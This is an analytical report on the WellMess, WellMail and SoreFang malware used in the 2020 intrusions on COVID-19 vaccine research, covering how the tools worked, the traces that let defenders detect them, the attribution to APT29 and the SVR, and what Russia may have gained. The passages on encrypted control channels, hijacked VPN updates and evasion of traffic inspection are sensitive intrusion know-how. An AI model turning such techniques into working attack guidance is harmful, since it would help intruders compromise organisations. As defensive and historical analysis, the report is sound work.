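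WellMail doesn't need its own file-copying function because a script can copy files. It is easier to catch in one way, because it writes each script to disk, where a defender might find it.

All of WellMail's traffic uses an encrypted connection on which both sides must present a certificate. Many organisations inspect their staff's encrypted traffic with a device that intercepts the connection and poses as the website. Such a device could not present the right certificate, so WellMail would reject it. The certificate requirement also keeps out researchers who scan the internet for control servers and try to communicate with them. The protection is weaker against someone who has the malware, because each copy contains its own certificate and the matching private key. An investigator could in principle use them to pose as an infected machine, though not as the server.

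PwC found that WellMail had its own relay, with almost the same design as WellMess's. The relay's instructions use email terms, such as "inbox" for results and "spam" for scripts awaiting delivery. When the hackers wanted a result, the relay copied it to a folder that mail servers on Linux commonly use. PwC suggested that the hackers might have run a mail server on the same machine, logged in to pick up the files, and then deleted them. The two relay programs first surfaced within 22 minutes of each other on 4 May 2020, so the same person may have found or submitted both.

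PwC was almost certain that the same hackers had developed and used both tools. It could not tell whether they used WellMail together with WellMess or as its successor.

### SoreFang

The July advisory also described SoreFang, a first-stage downloader, which hackers use early in a break-in to report on the infected machine and fetch the main malware. The NCSC linked it to WellMess because a copy of each used the same control server. The NCSC did not name the malware that SoreFang fetched or say that the hackers had used SoreFang against a vaccine developer.

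SoreFang exploited a flaw in VPN products from the Chinese company Sangfor. Staff computers with Sangfor's VPN program received updates from their organisation's VPN server, and CISA's *MAR-10296782-1.v1* found that the program did not properly check whether an update was genuine. Hackers who had taken over the server could replace the update with SoreFang, which the computers would then download and run.

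Once running, SoreFang listed the machine's folders and collected details of the machine, its users, its network settings and the programs in use. It sent this information to the control server, then requested further malware every 15 minutes and ran whatever arrived. It also contained settings for a scheduled task, a Windows feature that starts a program at set times, so that it could stay on the machine.

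SoreFang's encryption was much weaker than WellMess's. It used RC6 with a new key for each session, but sent the key along with the data. Anyone who recorded the traffic and knew where to find the key could decrypt it.

The NCSC cautioned that APT29 was not behind all attacks on Sangfor products. Lee and colleagues found that some antivirus programs labelled a SoreFang file as the work of DarkHotel, a group that mostly targets East Asia.

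### Traces in the files

Antivirus software did not reliably detect these tools even in 2020. CISA's report on WellMail lists no antivirus products that recognised either WellMail file, and four that recognised the Linux copy of WellMess described above. Defenders had a better chance of finding the malware by searching for traces the developers had left in the files.

Function names were the most useful for detecting the malware. Go normally keeps them in the finished program, and analysts can often recover them even after a developer has tried to remove them. JPCERT/CC published 45 function names from WellMess in July 2018. Two years later, the NCSC issued a detection rule that flagged any Windows or Linux program containing at least one of 49 names. These were the 45 on JPCERT/CC's list and four from the DNS channel that the developers had since added. Renaming functions is easy, so it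 is surprising that the group did not do it. Perhaps it expected few of its targets to run such searches.

The developers also made spelling mistakes. WellMess contains a function named "Choise", and one copy gave its browser name as "Mozzila" instead of "Mozilla". SoreFang has a message about "All usres directory", an error message that begins "I can not het information" and a scheduled task named "SangforUpade". The NCSC put several of these mistakes into its detection rules, because a misspelling such as "Choise" appears in very few harmless programs.

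Investigators could use the certificates to identify servers as well as malware files. WellMess certificates had "Tunis" in the country field, which should hold a two-letter code, and "IT" as the organisation. WellMail certificates had the name of GMO GlobalSign, a real certificate company. Both tools' certificates also had the identifier 0102030406, which looks like an unchanged placeholder. Because other people may have used the same placeholder, the NCSC's rules also required one of the organisation names. The NCSC said that searching for these certificates could reveal more servers. In 2021, SecurityWeek reported that the security company RiskIQ had used certificates and internet addresses to find more than 30 control servers for WellMess.

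Go programs can also record the folder in which the developers built them. PwC relied on this to find both relays. Copies of WellMess and its relay contained a path through a folder named "BotUI", and copies of WellMail and its relay had a similar path with "Mail" in place of "BotUI". "UI" commonly stands for "user interface", so the hackers may have produced new copies through some kind of control panel. The paths end in a number or a name, which PwC took as a clue to the targets.

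These traces connect the files to each other, but a developer can fake almost any of them. According to CISA's reports, one copy of SoreFang is marked as built on 28 March 2018, 23 minutes after a .NET copy of WellMess. The same SoreFang file contains settings dated July 2019, so somebody probably falsified the build date.

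## How the campaign was traced to Russian foreign intelligence

To attribute the vaccine research intrusions to the SVR, an investigator has to establish five things: that the intruders used WellMess and WellMail, that the same people made both tools, that those people are APT29, that APT29 belongs to Russian intelligence, and that the service behind it is the SVR. The agencies published a good deal about the malware, but they published no evidence for their conclusion that WellMess belongs to APT29, and private analysts who tried to verify it could not.

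### WellMess and WellMail at the vaccine developers

In July 2020 outsiders could not verify the agencies' claim that the malware had been found at vaccine developers. The NCSC wrote that APT29 was using WellMess and WellMail against organisations around the world, including vaccine developers, and had installed one or the other "in some cases". It did not say which tool it had found where. Analysts could download many copies of WellMess but knew of none that came from a vaccine laboratory. The phrase "in some cases" also seems to imply that the agencies linked other break-ins to the group without finding either tool, using evidence they did not describe.

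Better evidence came in September, when PwC (2020) examined the names of the folders in which the hackers had built their copies of the malware. Most were numbers, but two probably stood for a Canadian vaccine research company and a university that had set up an epidemic research centre with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A folder name shows only that somebody prepared a copy for a target, not that the copy ever ran there. Still, PwC found the names without the agencies' help, and it seems unlikely that they were planted.

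In April 2021 the FBI and DHS published an account of the break-ins that is enough to show Russian foreign intelligence was responsible, for anyone who trusts the FBI, although the bureau published no forensic reports. WellMess is the only malware the account mentions, so the claim that the hackers also used WellMail against vaccine developers still rests on the July 2020 advisory.

### One maker for two tools

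This claim was the easiest for outsiders to check, because the evidence is in the files. Both tools' certificates have the same placeholder identifier, and the NCSC listed one internet address as a control server for both. The two relay programs that PwC compared have similar designs, use the same two file names for a private key and a certificate, and keep their logs with the same free software package.

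Some of these similarities are weak evidence, since any Go programmer can use that logging package. The matching certificates and nearly identical build folders are much less likely to be coincidence. PwC was almost certain that one group was behind both tools, and little in the public evidence contradicts this. One team could have supplied two sets of hackers, but the shared control server makes that less likely.

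### From WellMess to APT29

The NCSC did not say why it connected WellMess and WellMail with APT29. The closest it came was to list four servers that had the WellMail certificate and describe them as operated by APT29 but not necessarily used for WellMail. It may have known what else the group did with those servers, or it may have inferred the owner from the certificate.

PwC's published view changed within weeks. *How WellMess malware has been used to target COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), which PwC published on the day of the advisory, credited the improvements in WellMess to Blue Kitsune, the firm's name for APT29, without expressing doubt. In August PwC wrote that it could not definitively tie WellMess to a particular group from the information it had. It did note a resemblance to Seaduke, an APT29 tool that security companies had described in 2015. The operators of both tools relayed commands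 and results through other people's hacked websites, and both tools put information about each message in encrypted cookies and disguised the message itself as scrambled text. PwC cautioned that these techniques are not unique to APT29, so the resemblance fits the agencies' conclusion but would not have been enough to reach it.

The Russian security company Kaspersky had more experience of WellMess than most. It had documented attacks on companies and government institutions in the Middle East and North Africa, and from March 2020 it saw the number of control servers rise. In Kaspersky's *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020), the researcher David Emm said the company had found no servers, code or distinctive techniques that linked WellMess to any specific group. Kaspersky also writes in *WellMess*, its catalogue entry for the malware, that there is not enough evidence for an attribution.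 Researchers at PwC and Cisco, which are not Russian companies, got no further, so Kaspersky's nationality alone is a weak reason to discount its opinion.

Lee and colleagues at Cisco followed the public clues, starting with the control server of a WellMess copy from 2018. The server's internet address had also hosted a domain with "onedrive-jp" in its name. During the same period, that domain was connected to a second address, which for about a week in April 2018 hosted another domain that Microsoft had linked to attacks by APT28 on American political institutions. APT28 is a different Russian group, which Western governments place in the GRU. The researchers rightly called this evidence weak, since many unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an address, and this trail runs through two addresses and two domains. They also found a Chinese-language post that ascribed WellMess to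 an unknown group labeled APT-C-42.

Cisco's researchers could neither confirm nor refute the agencies' attribution, but they thought the agencies probably had solid evidence that companies cannot collect. That is a reasonable presumption, though it means trusting the agencies on the claim that connects the malware to everything publicly known about APT29. The FBI called the WellMess break-ins a departure from the SVR's historic methods, which gives some reason to think the agencies did not rely only on resemblance to earlier SVR operations.

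### SoreFang and DarkHotel

SoreFang, the downloader that exploited Sangfor's VPN software, complicates the attribution. The NCSC lists the same server address for SoreFang, WellMess and WellMail, but the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had already blamed another group for attacks on Sangfor devices.

In April 2020 the security company Qihoo 360 reported that the hacking group DarkHotel had been attacking Chinese government agencies since March through a previously unknown flaw in Sangfor's VPN. According to SecurityWeek, some in the industry tie DarkHotel to South Korea, while Qihoo 360 said only that the group was on the Korean Peninsula and that its victims included North Korea. Binary Defense, another security company, said that the attackers had targeted more than 200 VPN servers and that other researchers were less sure DarkHotel was responsible.

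Lee and colleagues raised two possibilities and could not choose between them. Qihoo 360 may have been wrong, in which case the group behind WellMess might have carried out some or all of those attacks, or two groups may have exploited the same product at about the same time. Different hackers may also have used the shared server at different times, since people often rent and hijack servers.

Some antivirus products labeled a SoreFang file "DarkHotel", but this is weak evidence of a link to that group. The file had the name of Sangfor's VPN program, which the attackers in Qihoo 360's report had also replaced, so the antivirus companies may have just followed that report. Somebody had submitted the file to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, on 21 January 2020, well before the attacks that Qihoo 360 dated to March. Lee and colleagues' link to DarkHotel also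 starts from this file, which they treated as a copy of WellMess but the NCSC lists under SoreFang, a different program.

If SoreFang turned out to belong to DarkHotel, the NCSC would have misjudged one shared server. The case on the vaccine break-ins does not depend on SoreFang, which no agency has reported at a vaccine developer. The episode is mainly a reason for caution about using shared servers as evidence. A control server common to three pieces of malware is stronger evidence than Cisco's indirect trail to APT28, but it is the same kind of evidence.

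### How sure the agencies were

The four agencies named on the July advisory differed in what they endorsed. The NCSC and CSE assessed that APT29 was almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services. The NSA agreed with the attribution and the details. CISA endorsed only the technical detail and the advice on defence, although CSE wrote in its own statement that CISA supported the assessment.

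CISA's job is to protect networks, not to spy on foreign governments, so its narrower endorsement probably reflects its role rather than doubt. Nine months later it co-issued an advisory that lists the WellMess attacks among the SVR's activities. The agreement between the British, Canadian and American agencies is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance and their agencies may have relied on the same sources.

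British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists seven terms, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% and above). "Highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%. Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how well supported the judgement is, so a judgement can be "highly likely" and still rest on thin reporting. The agencies published no confidence rating for the vaccine campaign.

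The UK government's *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* (2020) states that the NCSC was at least 95% sure that APT29 was part of Russian intelligence. The NCSC put the chance that the hackers wanted information on vaccine research, or on the virus itself, at 80 to 90%.

Neither figure covers the claim that the hackers behind WellMess were APT29, which has the least public evidence. The NCSC stated it as fact, without a probability. If a reader gives that claim a 90% chance of being true, and APT29 a 95% chance of being part of Russian intelligence, the chance that the vaccine hackers worked for Russia is about 86%. On the British scale, that is "highly likely" rather than "almost certain". The agencies may well have been more confident.

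British ministers went further than the analysts. Three days after the advisory, Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab said he was "absolutely confident" that Russian intelligence was responsible, according to The Moscow Times' *UK 'Confident' Moscow Helped Hackers Target Virus Vaccine* (2020). He added that the aim was "either to sabotage or to profit". The advisory mentions theft but not sabotage.

### From APT29 to the SVR

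The best public evidence on who runs APT29 comes from Dutch intelligence and was reported in the newspaper de Volkskrant. The paper's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* describes how hackers from the AIVD got into the computer network of a university building next to Red Square in the summer of 2014. About ten people usually worked there. The Dutch also took over a security camera in the hallway, photographed everyone who went in, and compared the faces with those of known Russian spies. They concluded that the SVR led APT29.

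The AIVD could see what the group did on its computers as well as who came through the door. In November 2014 it saw the group prepare an attack on the US State Department and warned the Americans. This ties the people in the photographs to a particular break-in, which a misspelling or a rented server could not do. The Moscow Times (2018) added the circumstantial detail that the location fits the old campus of Moscow State University, home to an institute that has traditionally sent many graduates to the SVR.

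The newspaper relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources, the AIVD declined to respond, and nobody has published the photographs. The Dutch had access for one to two and a half years, so they lost it by about the beginning of 2017. The first WellMess break-ins that anyone has described date from January 2018. The Dutch operation is therefore good evidence that the SVR ran APT29, at least at that time, but it probably cannot explain how the agencies tied WellMess to the group.

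If the Dutch account is right, the Americans had known for years which service was involved. The July 2020 advisory nevertheless referred only to "the Russian intelligence services", probably because the agencies that issued it chose not to name the service.

That changed on 15 April 2021, when the American and British governments named the SVR in connection with the SolarWinds operation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) equated the SVR with APT29 and said that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the attribution. That phrase applied to SolarWinds, not the vaccine campaign. The NCSC's *UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds compromise* (2021) judged it "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible. "High confidence" describes the strength of the basis for a judgement, while "highly likely" expresses a probability.

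The UK government's *Russia*, a press release from the same day, omits the vaccine campaign from its list of SVR operations. The list covers spying on foreign and defence ministries since at least 2011 and on research institutes and think tanks since at least 2015, as well as the SolarWinds hack in 2020.

That day, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI listed "targeting COVID-19 research facilities through deploying WellMess malware" among the SVR's recent activities. They cited the July 2020 advisory, which does not mention the SVR, so they seem to have combined two existing judgements, that APT29 had attacked the vaccine developers and that APT29 was the SVR. The FBI added the findings of its own investigation eleven days later. On 7 May, Britain's NCSC also listed the vaccine campaign among the attacks that the two governments attributed to the SVR, in *Further TTPs associated with SVR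 cyber actors* (2021).

None of these documents names an officer, unit or building, or explains how the agencies established that APT29 and the SVR are the same.

### The Russian denials

On the day of the advisory, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Moscow had no information about who might have hacked British companies and research centres, but that "Russia has nothing to do with these attempts". SecurityWeek's *Kremlin Denies UK Claims of Vote Meddling, Vaccine Hacking* (2020) also quotes Maria Zakharova of the foreign ministry, who complained that Britain was threatening to retaliate without offering evidence. She may have been responding to a separate accusation made that day, that Russians had tried to interfere in Britain's 2019 election.

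The complaint about evidence is partly fair. The agencies published detailed evidence about the malware, but the public could not check how they linked it to APT29. When the US government named the SVR in 2021, the Russian state news agency TASS objected that the documents contained no proof, and the White House fact sheet does not contain any. Governments usually withhold such proof because publishing it could reveal the source. In this case, according to de Volkskrant, the Dutch were furious when American officials told reporters that a "western ally" had helped.

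Andrei Kelin, Russia's ambassador in London, went further, telling the BBC on 19 July that he did not believe the story and that "to attribute any kind of computer hackers to any country, it is impossible". If that were true, Peskov could not have known that the hackers were not Russian.

Kelin had a point about technical clues, which can be faked. Lee and colleagues give the example of Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Its makers had copied features from several other groups, so technical analysis alone could not identify them. Someone could likewise have built WellMess to look like APT29's work, but then it is strange that the resemblance to Seaduke is so faint and that Kaspersky found none.

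But governments can identify hackers without relying on their code. They can photograph them at the door, as the Dutch reportedly did, or watch them work from inside their network. De Volkskrant also reported, citing one American source, that the NSA got into the phones of several senior Russian intelligence officers in late 2015. Attribution is therefore possible, and there is credible reporting that it happened with APT29, but the public cannot tell whether the agencies had equally good evidence on WellMess.

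### Evidence since 2020

Later disclosures have strengthened the case somewhat, mostly by adding to what the agencies say. The most useful is the NCSC's May 2021 advisory. According to the advisory, after the July 2020 exposure the hackers turned to Sliver, a free tool that security testers use to simulate attacks, probably to keep their access to some existing WellMess and WellMail victims. They often used separate control servers for each Sliver victim, as the SolarWinds hackers had done. This is the only specific similarity between the two operations that the NCSC pointed out in the advisory. It suggests a link, but other careful hackers could do the same.

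Companies have found more of the infrastructure without testing whether APT29 uses it. In July 2021, RiskIQ listed WellMess servers that it had "high confidence" APT29 was using, but it had found no malware that communicated with them, according to The Register's *Here's 30 servers Russian intelligence uses to fling malware at the West* (2021). RiskIQ identified the servers by their similarity to known WellMess servers, so its confidence seems to depend on the agencies having correctly attributed WellMess to APT29.

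The IT company NTT started from RiskIQ's findings and traced further layers of servers. NTT's *The layered infrastructure operated by APT29* reports that the hackers had recently targeted the email servers of diplomatic bodies in South America and northern Africa. Diplomats are APT29's traditional targets, so this fits the attribution better than another round of attacks on telecoms companies would have, although other countries' spies are interested in diplomats too.

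Recorded Future's *Additional Entities Targeted by DarkSide Affiliate, TAG-21* links WellMess and Sliver infrastructure to the targets of a criminal who used the DarkSide ransomware and had broken into the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. This could mean that criminals had access to WellMess, which would weaken the attribution to Russian intelligence. It could equally mean that two sets of hackers had found the same badly protected organisations, which is common when both scan the internet for known flaws. Sliver is also free for anyone to use, so a Sliver server is weak evidence of who owns it.

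## Who was targeted, what was taken and whether it helped Russia

No government has named a vaccine developer that the SVR attacked. The July 2020 advisory mentions only "various organisations" in Britain, Canada and the United States, and the FBI's account of April 2021 adds no names. British newspapers reported that the hackers had targeted the University of Oxford and Imperial College London, which is plausible, but those were also the two most obvious guesses. Security agencies usually keep victims' identities secret, partly so that other organisations will keep reporting break-ins to them. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on clues that the hackers left in their malware.

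### The number 73

The best clue to the number of targets is the identifier, usually a number, at the end of the build path in copies of WellMess and WellMail. PwC presumed that this number went up with each new target. The highest it had seen was 73, so it wrote that there had "potentially been 73 targets" of the two tools.

That is not a count of break-ins, since the hackers may never have installed some of the copies they built. They may also have built several copies for one target, such as one for its Windows machines and another for its Linux servers. If they did, and each copy got its own number, there were fewer than 73 targets.

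The real total could also be higher. PwC could see only the copies that somebody had found and shared, and the hackers may have numbered others above 73. The NCSC's advisory listed just 32 WellMess files, so analysts have probably never seen most of the numbered copies. Targets that the hackers identified by name may have no number, and the hackers seem to have used neither tool in some break-ins.

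The figure of 73 is not a count of vaccine organisations either, because the hackers were already using these identifiers in 2019. Kaspersky lists government bodies, telecoms companies and contractors in the Middle East, North Africa and the EU as targets of WellMess. It saw a new campaign using the malware about every three months, with a peak in autumn 2019, before anyone had reported a case of COVID-19. If the identifiers are numbered in chronological order, many of them probably belong to government bodies and telecoms companies. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many belong to vaccine developers, and it could be a handful.

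Some identifiers were words instead of numbers. PwC thought each word referred either to the device or service the malware was disguised as, or to the organisation the hackers were targeting. It linked one word to a Canadian vaccine company and another to a university that works with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but named neither organisation.

The Canadian company fits what the agencies had said. The university is more surprising, since the advisory covers only Britain, Canada and the United States. Agencies from those three countries wrote it, though, so it isn't evidence that the hackers left others alone. If PwC is right, the SVR was also interested in research in China, which has friendly relations with Russia, and in epidemic control more broadly as well as vaccines. The UK government had allowed for this broader interest in July 2020 by mentioning research on the virus itself.

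### Whether the hackers stole anything

Officials did not confirm any theft when they published the advisory. DW reported that it was unclear whether the hackers had taken information, and that the NCSC did not believe they had compromised individuals' confidential data. Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, saw no reason to believe that the group had succeeded, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *UK says Russia is trying to steal COVID-19 vax data*. American officials sounded less sure, suggesting that the attacks were not hugely successful but were numerous enough to justify an international warning, according to *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*, a summary by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a US research group. No government reported that the hackers had damaged or altered any research.

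These statements are weak evidence that the hackers stole nothing. Martin spoke about five months into the campaign, on the day the NCSC released its rules for detecting WellMess, so some victims had probably not yet found the malware. Hackers who use genuine passwords leave few signs of theft, and victims generally cannot decrypt what WellMess sent. But a confirmed theft would have made the three governments' public accusation against Russia much stronger, so in July 2020 they probably either had no clear example or had one they could not disclose.

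In April 2021 the FBI and DHS described how the hackers had searched for research repositories. Their account makes clear that the hackers had entered several networks and knew what they were looking for, but it does not establish that they copied anything. The paper was advice for network defenders, who needed to know where intruders go more than what they steal.

At least one of these searches probably succeeded, because the group is skilled and control of Active Directory would have been very useful to it. This is a guess from the hackers' general record, and the agencies have published no file name, quantity of data or statement from a victim that would confirm it.

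### Whether Sputnik V copied a Western vaccine

Stolen vaccine data could have helped Russia copy a vaccine, follow its rivals' progress and orders, or embarrass those rivals. American officials seem to have thought the aim was copying. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the NSA said the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine and were not trying to sabotage anyone else's.

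The hackers are unlikely to have supplied the design of Sputnik V, the Russian vaccine developed by the Gamaleya Institute, because of how early Gamaleya began work. They seem to have started targeting vaccine researchers in about February 2020, and Gamaleya was already working on a prototype by early March, according to Baraniuk's article *Covid-19* in the medical journal BMJ. In the first half of April, the institute's director, Alexander Gintsburg, cited promising results in animals when he asked President Vladimir Putin on television for faster approval, BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported. To have those results by then, Gamaleya must have settled the design several weeks earlier. The hackers would have had to break in, find a rival's design and get it to Gamaleya within a month or so.

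Gamaleya had little reason to want somebody else's design because it already had its own adenovirus technique. For its COVID-19 vaccine it used two human adenoviruses, Ad26 in the first dose and Ad5 in the second. *Safety and immunogenicity of GamEvac-Combi, a heterologous rVSV- and rAd5-vectored Ebola vaccine* (Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the institute's earlier Ebola vaccine, which combined Ad5 with an unrelated virus.

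Sputnik V was first because Russia registered it before the large phase 3 trial, which began on 7 September, according to *Developmental Landscape of Potential Vaccine Candidates Based on Viral Vector*. *Current State of the First COVID-19 Vaccines* gives the trial's planned size as 40,000 people. Oxford or Moderna could also have registered a vaccine that summer if their regulators had accepted the same evidence. Stolen trial data would not have helped Gamaleya skip phase 3 legitimately, because results for one vaccine cannot prove that a different one protects people.

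Stolen data might still have helped with details, such as the dose, the gap between injections, the best way to measure antibodies, or how to grow the virus in large tanks. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that Russia did not gain much. Artur Isayev, founder of the Genetico centre in Moscow, told The Daily Beast in *The Real Reason Behind Russia's COVID-19 Vaccine Hacks* that "success is not about the right recipe". In his view, Russia lacked experience with data banks and with managing trials, which hackers can't steal.

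Russia also had trouble producing Sputnik V. An investigation by the Russian news site Meduza, summarised in The Bell's *Media investigation of Sputnik V reveals litany of errors*, found that factories struggled with cross-contamination and with the more complex second dose. Argentina received about 10 million first doses and almost cancelled its contract because of a shortage of second doses. Any Western manufacturing secrets the SVR may have obtained did not solve these problems. This is weak evidence about whether a theft took place, because AstraZeneca's process used a single adenovirus and would not have helped Gamaleya make its second one.

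### The R-Pharm argument

R-Pharm announced its deal to manufacture the Oxford vaccine on 17 July 2020, the day after the advisory. Kirill Dmitriev of the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), which backed Gamaleya, had already told journalists that the deal made spying pointless. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying, "There's nothing that needs to be stolen."

The dates do not support Dmitriev's claim very well. The hackers had been active since about February, but AstraZeneca said only in June that it was in talks with Russia, according to Reuters' *Despite theft allegations, Russia hails deal to make UK-developed COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). For most of the campaign, Russia had no right to make the vaccine and could not count on getting one. Dmitriev also had an interest in the matter, because R-Pharm was one of RDIF's portfolio companies.

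His claim that AstraZeneca was handing over the whole process also went further than the company's own account. According to Arkhipov and colleagues, AstraZeneca said it had transferred the vaccine vector (the modified virus) and that R-Pharm would produce the finished doses.

The deal is a fair argument against only one possible motive, stealing the recipe for the Oxford vaccine. A country negotiating to produce a vaccine has more reason than most to want the developer's private data on how well it is working, because sellers are rarely the first to disclose a product's faults.

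### The claim about AstraZeneca's blueprint

On 11 October 2021, 15 months after the advisory, the British tabloid The Sun reported that security services had told ministers that a Russian spy had stolen the blueprint of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine and that Russia had used it to help create Sputnik V. Meyer (2021), in *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca ‘blueprint’ to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine*, notes that the article tied this to the July 2020 warning about Cozy Bear. But The Sun also reported that a foreign agent had stolen the data "in person". If that is true, the theft was a traditional spying operation rather than a result of the hacking campaign.

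The article named no sources and, as Gizmodo pointed out, gave no details of the alleged theft. Damian Hinds, a Home Office minister, would neither confirm nor deny the story and spoke only in general about states engaging in industrial espionage (Taylor, 2021, *Minister refuses to deny whether Russian spies 'stole' Oxford vaccine blueprint*). British governments routinely refuse to comment on intelligence, so his refusal is not a sign that the story was true. AstraZeneca also declined to comment.

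RDIF replied the same day with a statement, reported in Interfax's *RDIF dismisses UK tabloid's allegations of using AstraZeneca's formula* (2021), that called the claim "another fake news and blatant lie based on anonymous sources". RDIF pointed out that AstraZeneca's vaccine uses the same chimpanzee adenovirus for both doses, while Sputnik V uses two different human adenoviruses, and that Gamaleya had used human adenoviruses in its work on Ebola and on MERS, a related coronavirus disease. It added that the two teams were running joint trials of a combination of their vaccines. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called The Sun "a very well-known, deeply unscientific newspaper".

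This answers the charge of copying convincingly, because the carriers are different viruses and Gamaleya's previous work explains where it got its own. In July 2020, when it suited him, RDIF's Dmitriev had played down the differences, telling Reuters that the Oxford vaccine rested on "some similar principles to the Russian vaccine". He was right both times, since both vaccines deliver the spike gene with an adenovirus, though not the same one. A copy would more naturally have come from CanSino, which also used Ad5, or the American company Johnson & Johnson, which used Ad26.

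The joint trials are weaker evidence against copying than RDIF implied. AstraZeneca signed the trial agreement with RDIF, Gamaleya and R-Pharm on 21 December 2020, according to RDIF (2020). A company would be unlikely to sign if it thought its new partner had copied its product, but AstraZeneca might not have known about any theft, or might have thought the trials worth doing anyway.

RDIF's statement also leaves open whether anybody stole AstraZeneca's data. Another tabloid, the Daily Express, repeated The Sun's story and then published a correction, which Russian television presented as an apology for the claim of theft. *Russian media claim British newspaper has denied Russian spies swiped AstraZeneca's blueprints*, by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, compared the texts. The Express had withdrawn the claim that Sputnik V was a copy, but a later version of its article still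 said that a spy stole the blueprint.

The Insider adds that RDIF's argument concerns only the adenovirus platform, which Gamaleya clearly already had. RDIF did not address whether stolen data could have helped Gamaleya adapt it to the new coronavirus. The Insider was right to call this possibility unverified, but it went too far in saying that the Express had "confirmed" the theft, because the Express was only repeating anonymous claims. Those claims are the only public evidence for the blueprint story.

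### Material to discredit other vaccines

Irina Borogan, co-author with Andrei Soldatov of *The Red Web*, a book on the Russian internet, gave The Daily Beast a different explanation in July 2020. She said the hackers were probably looking for signs of trouble at Western vaccine companies that Russia could use for propaganda. Russia might claim, for example, that a company was really researching a biological weapon. She said stealing scientific secrets had not been part of the group's approach before.

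Roman Dobrokhotov, an editor at The Insider, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Earlier Russian hacks he had covered, such as those on the emails of Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, aimed to discredit the victim, but the vaccine attacks reminded him of "the World War II hunt for nuclear bomb secrets".

The group's record counts against Borogan's explanation, since the US government blames the GRU rather than APT29 for the email leaks of 2016. HKCERT's *Hackers look to steal COVID-19 vaccine research* quotes Hultquist, an analyst at the security company Mandiant, as saying that APT29 "digs in for the long term". Nothing in the public record ties a leaked document to the WellMess break-ins at vaccine developers. The SVR could have passed documents to somebody else to release, but the best time to use damaging papers would have been before Western vaccines went on sale.

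Russian media did attack Western vaccines. DFRLab's *Kremlin media wrongly insists Sputnik V vaccine “successfully” submitted for EU approval* (2021) describes a February 2021 story that said the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had not stopped elderly Germans from catching the virus, and that Sputnik V produced more antibodies than the Oxford vaccine. Neither claim required stolen data. DW had reported the outbreak behind the first, in a nursing home in Belm, Germany, where 14 residents tested positive after two doses. Scientists had published the antibody measurements behind the second in The Lancet, though DFRLab doubted that they supported a comparison.

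Meyer notes that RDIF itself regularly attacked rivals on social media, including AstraZeneca, whose vaccine R-Pharm had agreed to make. The deal therefore did not stop Russian officials from disparaging the Oxford vaccine. But they had a commercial motive to do so mainly from August 2020, when Sputnik V became a product to sell, and the hackers had started six months earlier.

### Rivals' progress and orders

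The evidence best fits spying to track rivals' progress. HC3 (2024) describes APT29 as a group that collects intelligence to support Russia's foreign and security policy, and in 2020 few subjects mattered more to foreign policy than who would get a working vaccine and when. The NCSC expected the group to continue its campaign "as they seek to answer additional intelligence questions relating to the pandemic", which fits a service reporting to its government better than one supplying a laboratory.

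This purpose is also consistent with Gamaleya's timetable. The Kremlin badly wanted to be first, and when Putin announced the registration of Sputnik V he said, "We are the first to register one." To be confident of being first, his officials had to know that no Western regulator was about to approve a vaccine. Developers announced the start of each trial and published early results, but they kept other things private, such as side effects under investigation, problems at factories and when they expected a trial to have enough infections to show whether the vaccine worked. This information could have helped Russia decide how quickly to register its own vaccine and how hard to press for the Oxford deal.

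All of this shows that the information would have been useful, but no agency has cited an intercepted report or a Russian decision based on stolen vaccine data. The Kremlin might have made the same decisions from newspaper reports alone.

If Russia did know its rivals' plans, it could do little with them. By October 2021, 70 countries had approved Sputnik V, but the World Health Organization and the EU had not. According to Meyer, the EU's ambassador in Moscow said Russia was holding up European approval by repeatedly postponing an inspection. Kier and Stronski (2021), in *Russia's Vaccine Diplomacy Is Mostly Smoke and Mirrors*, blame the vaccine's loss of appeal on scarce data, broken promises and corruption, none of which Russia could have fixed by spying on Pfizer.

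### The European Medicines Agency breach

There is reporting on what Russian spies wanted to know for only one break-in. The target was the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the Amsterdam-based body that evaluates medicines for the EU, rather than a vaccine developer. EMA disclosed the cyberattack on 9 December 2020. BioNTech announced the same day that intruders had accessed documents from the application for its vaccine with Pfizer, according to Sophos' *Was there a COVID-19 vaccine hack against the European Medicines Agency*. EMA said the intruders had accessed a limited number of documents belonging to other organisations, and that its timetable for evaluating vaccines had not changed.

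In March 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that both China and Russia had spied on EMA, China in the first half of 2020 and Russia later that year. According to Engadget's summary, the newspaper's sources said the Russians had access for more than a month and were interested in where the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was going and how much of it buyers had ordered. This information would clearly have been useful to a government trying to sell Sputnik V abroad, because countries facing a long wait for Pfizer's vaccine were likely customers, but it was not needed to copy the vaccine.

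In January 2021, EMA announced that some of the stolen documents had also been leaked online. The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analysis from early 2021, describes about 20 documents totalling some 900 pages, among them emails from EMA's senior managers, confidential reports by its scientific staff and presentations from Pfizer and BioNTech. According to Dutch journalists who read them, the documents showed that staff still had questions about the vaccine in late November and felt under heavy pressure from the European Commission to approve it quickly. The documents did not show that any question had gone unanswered.

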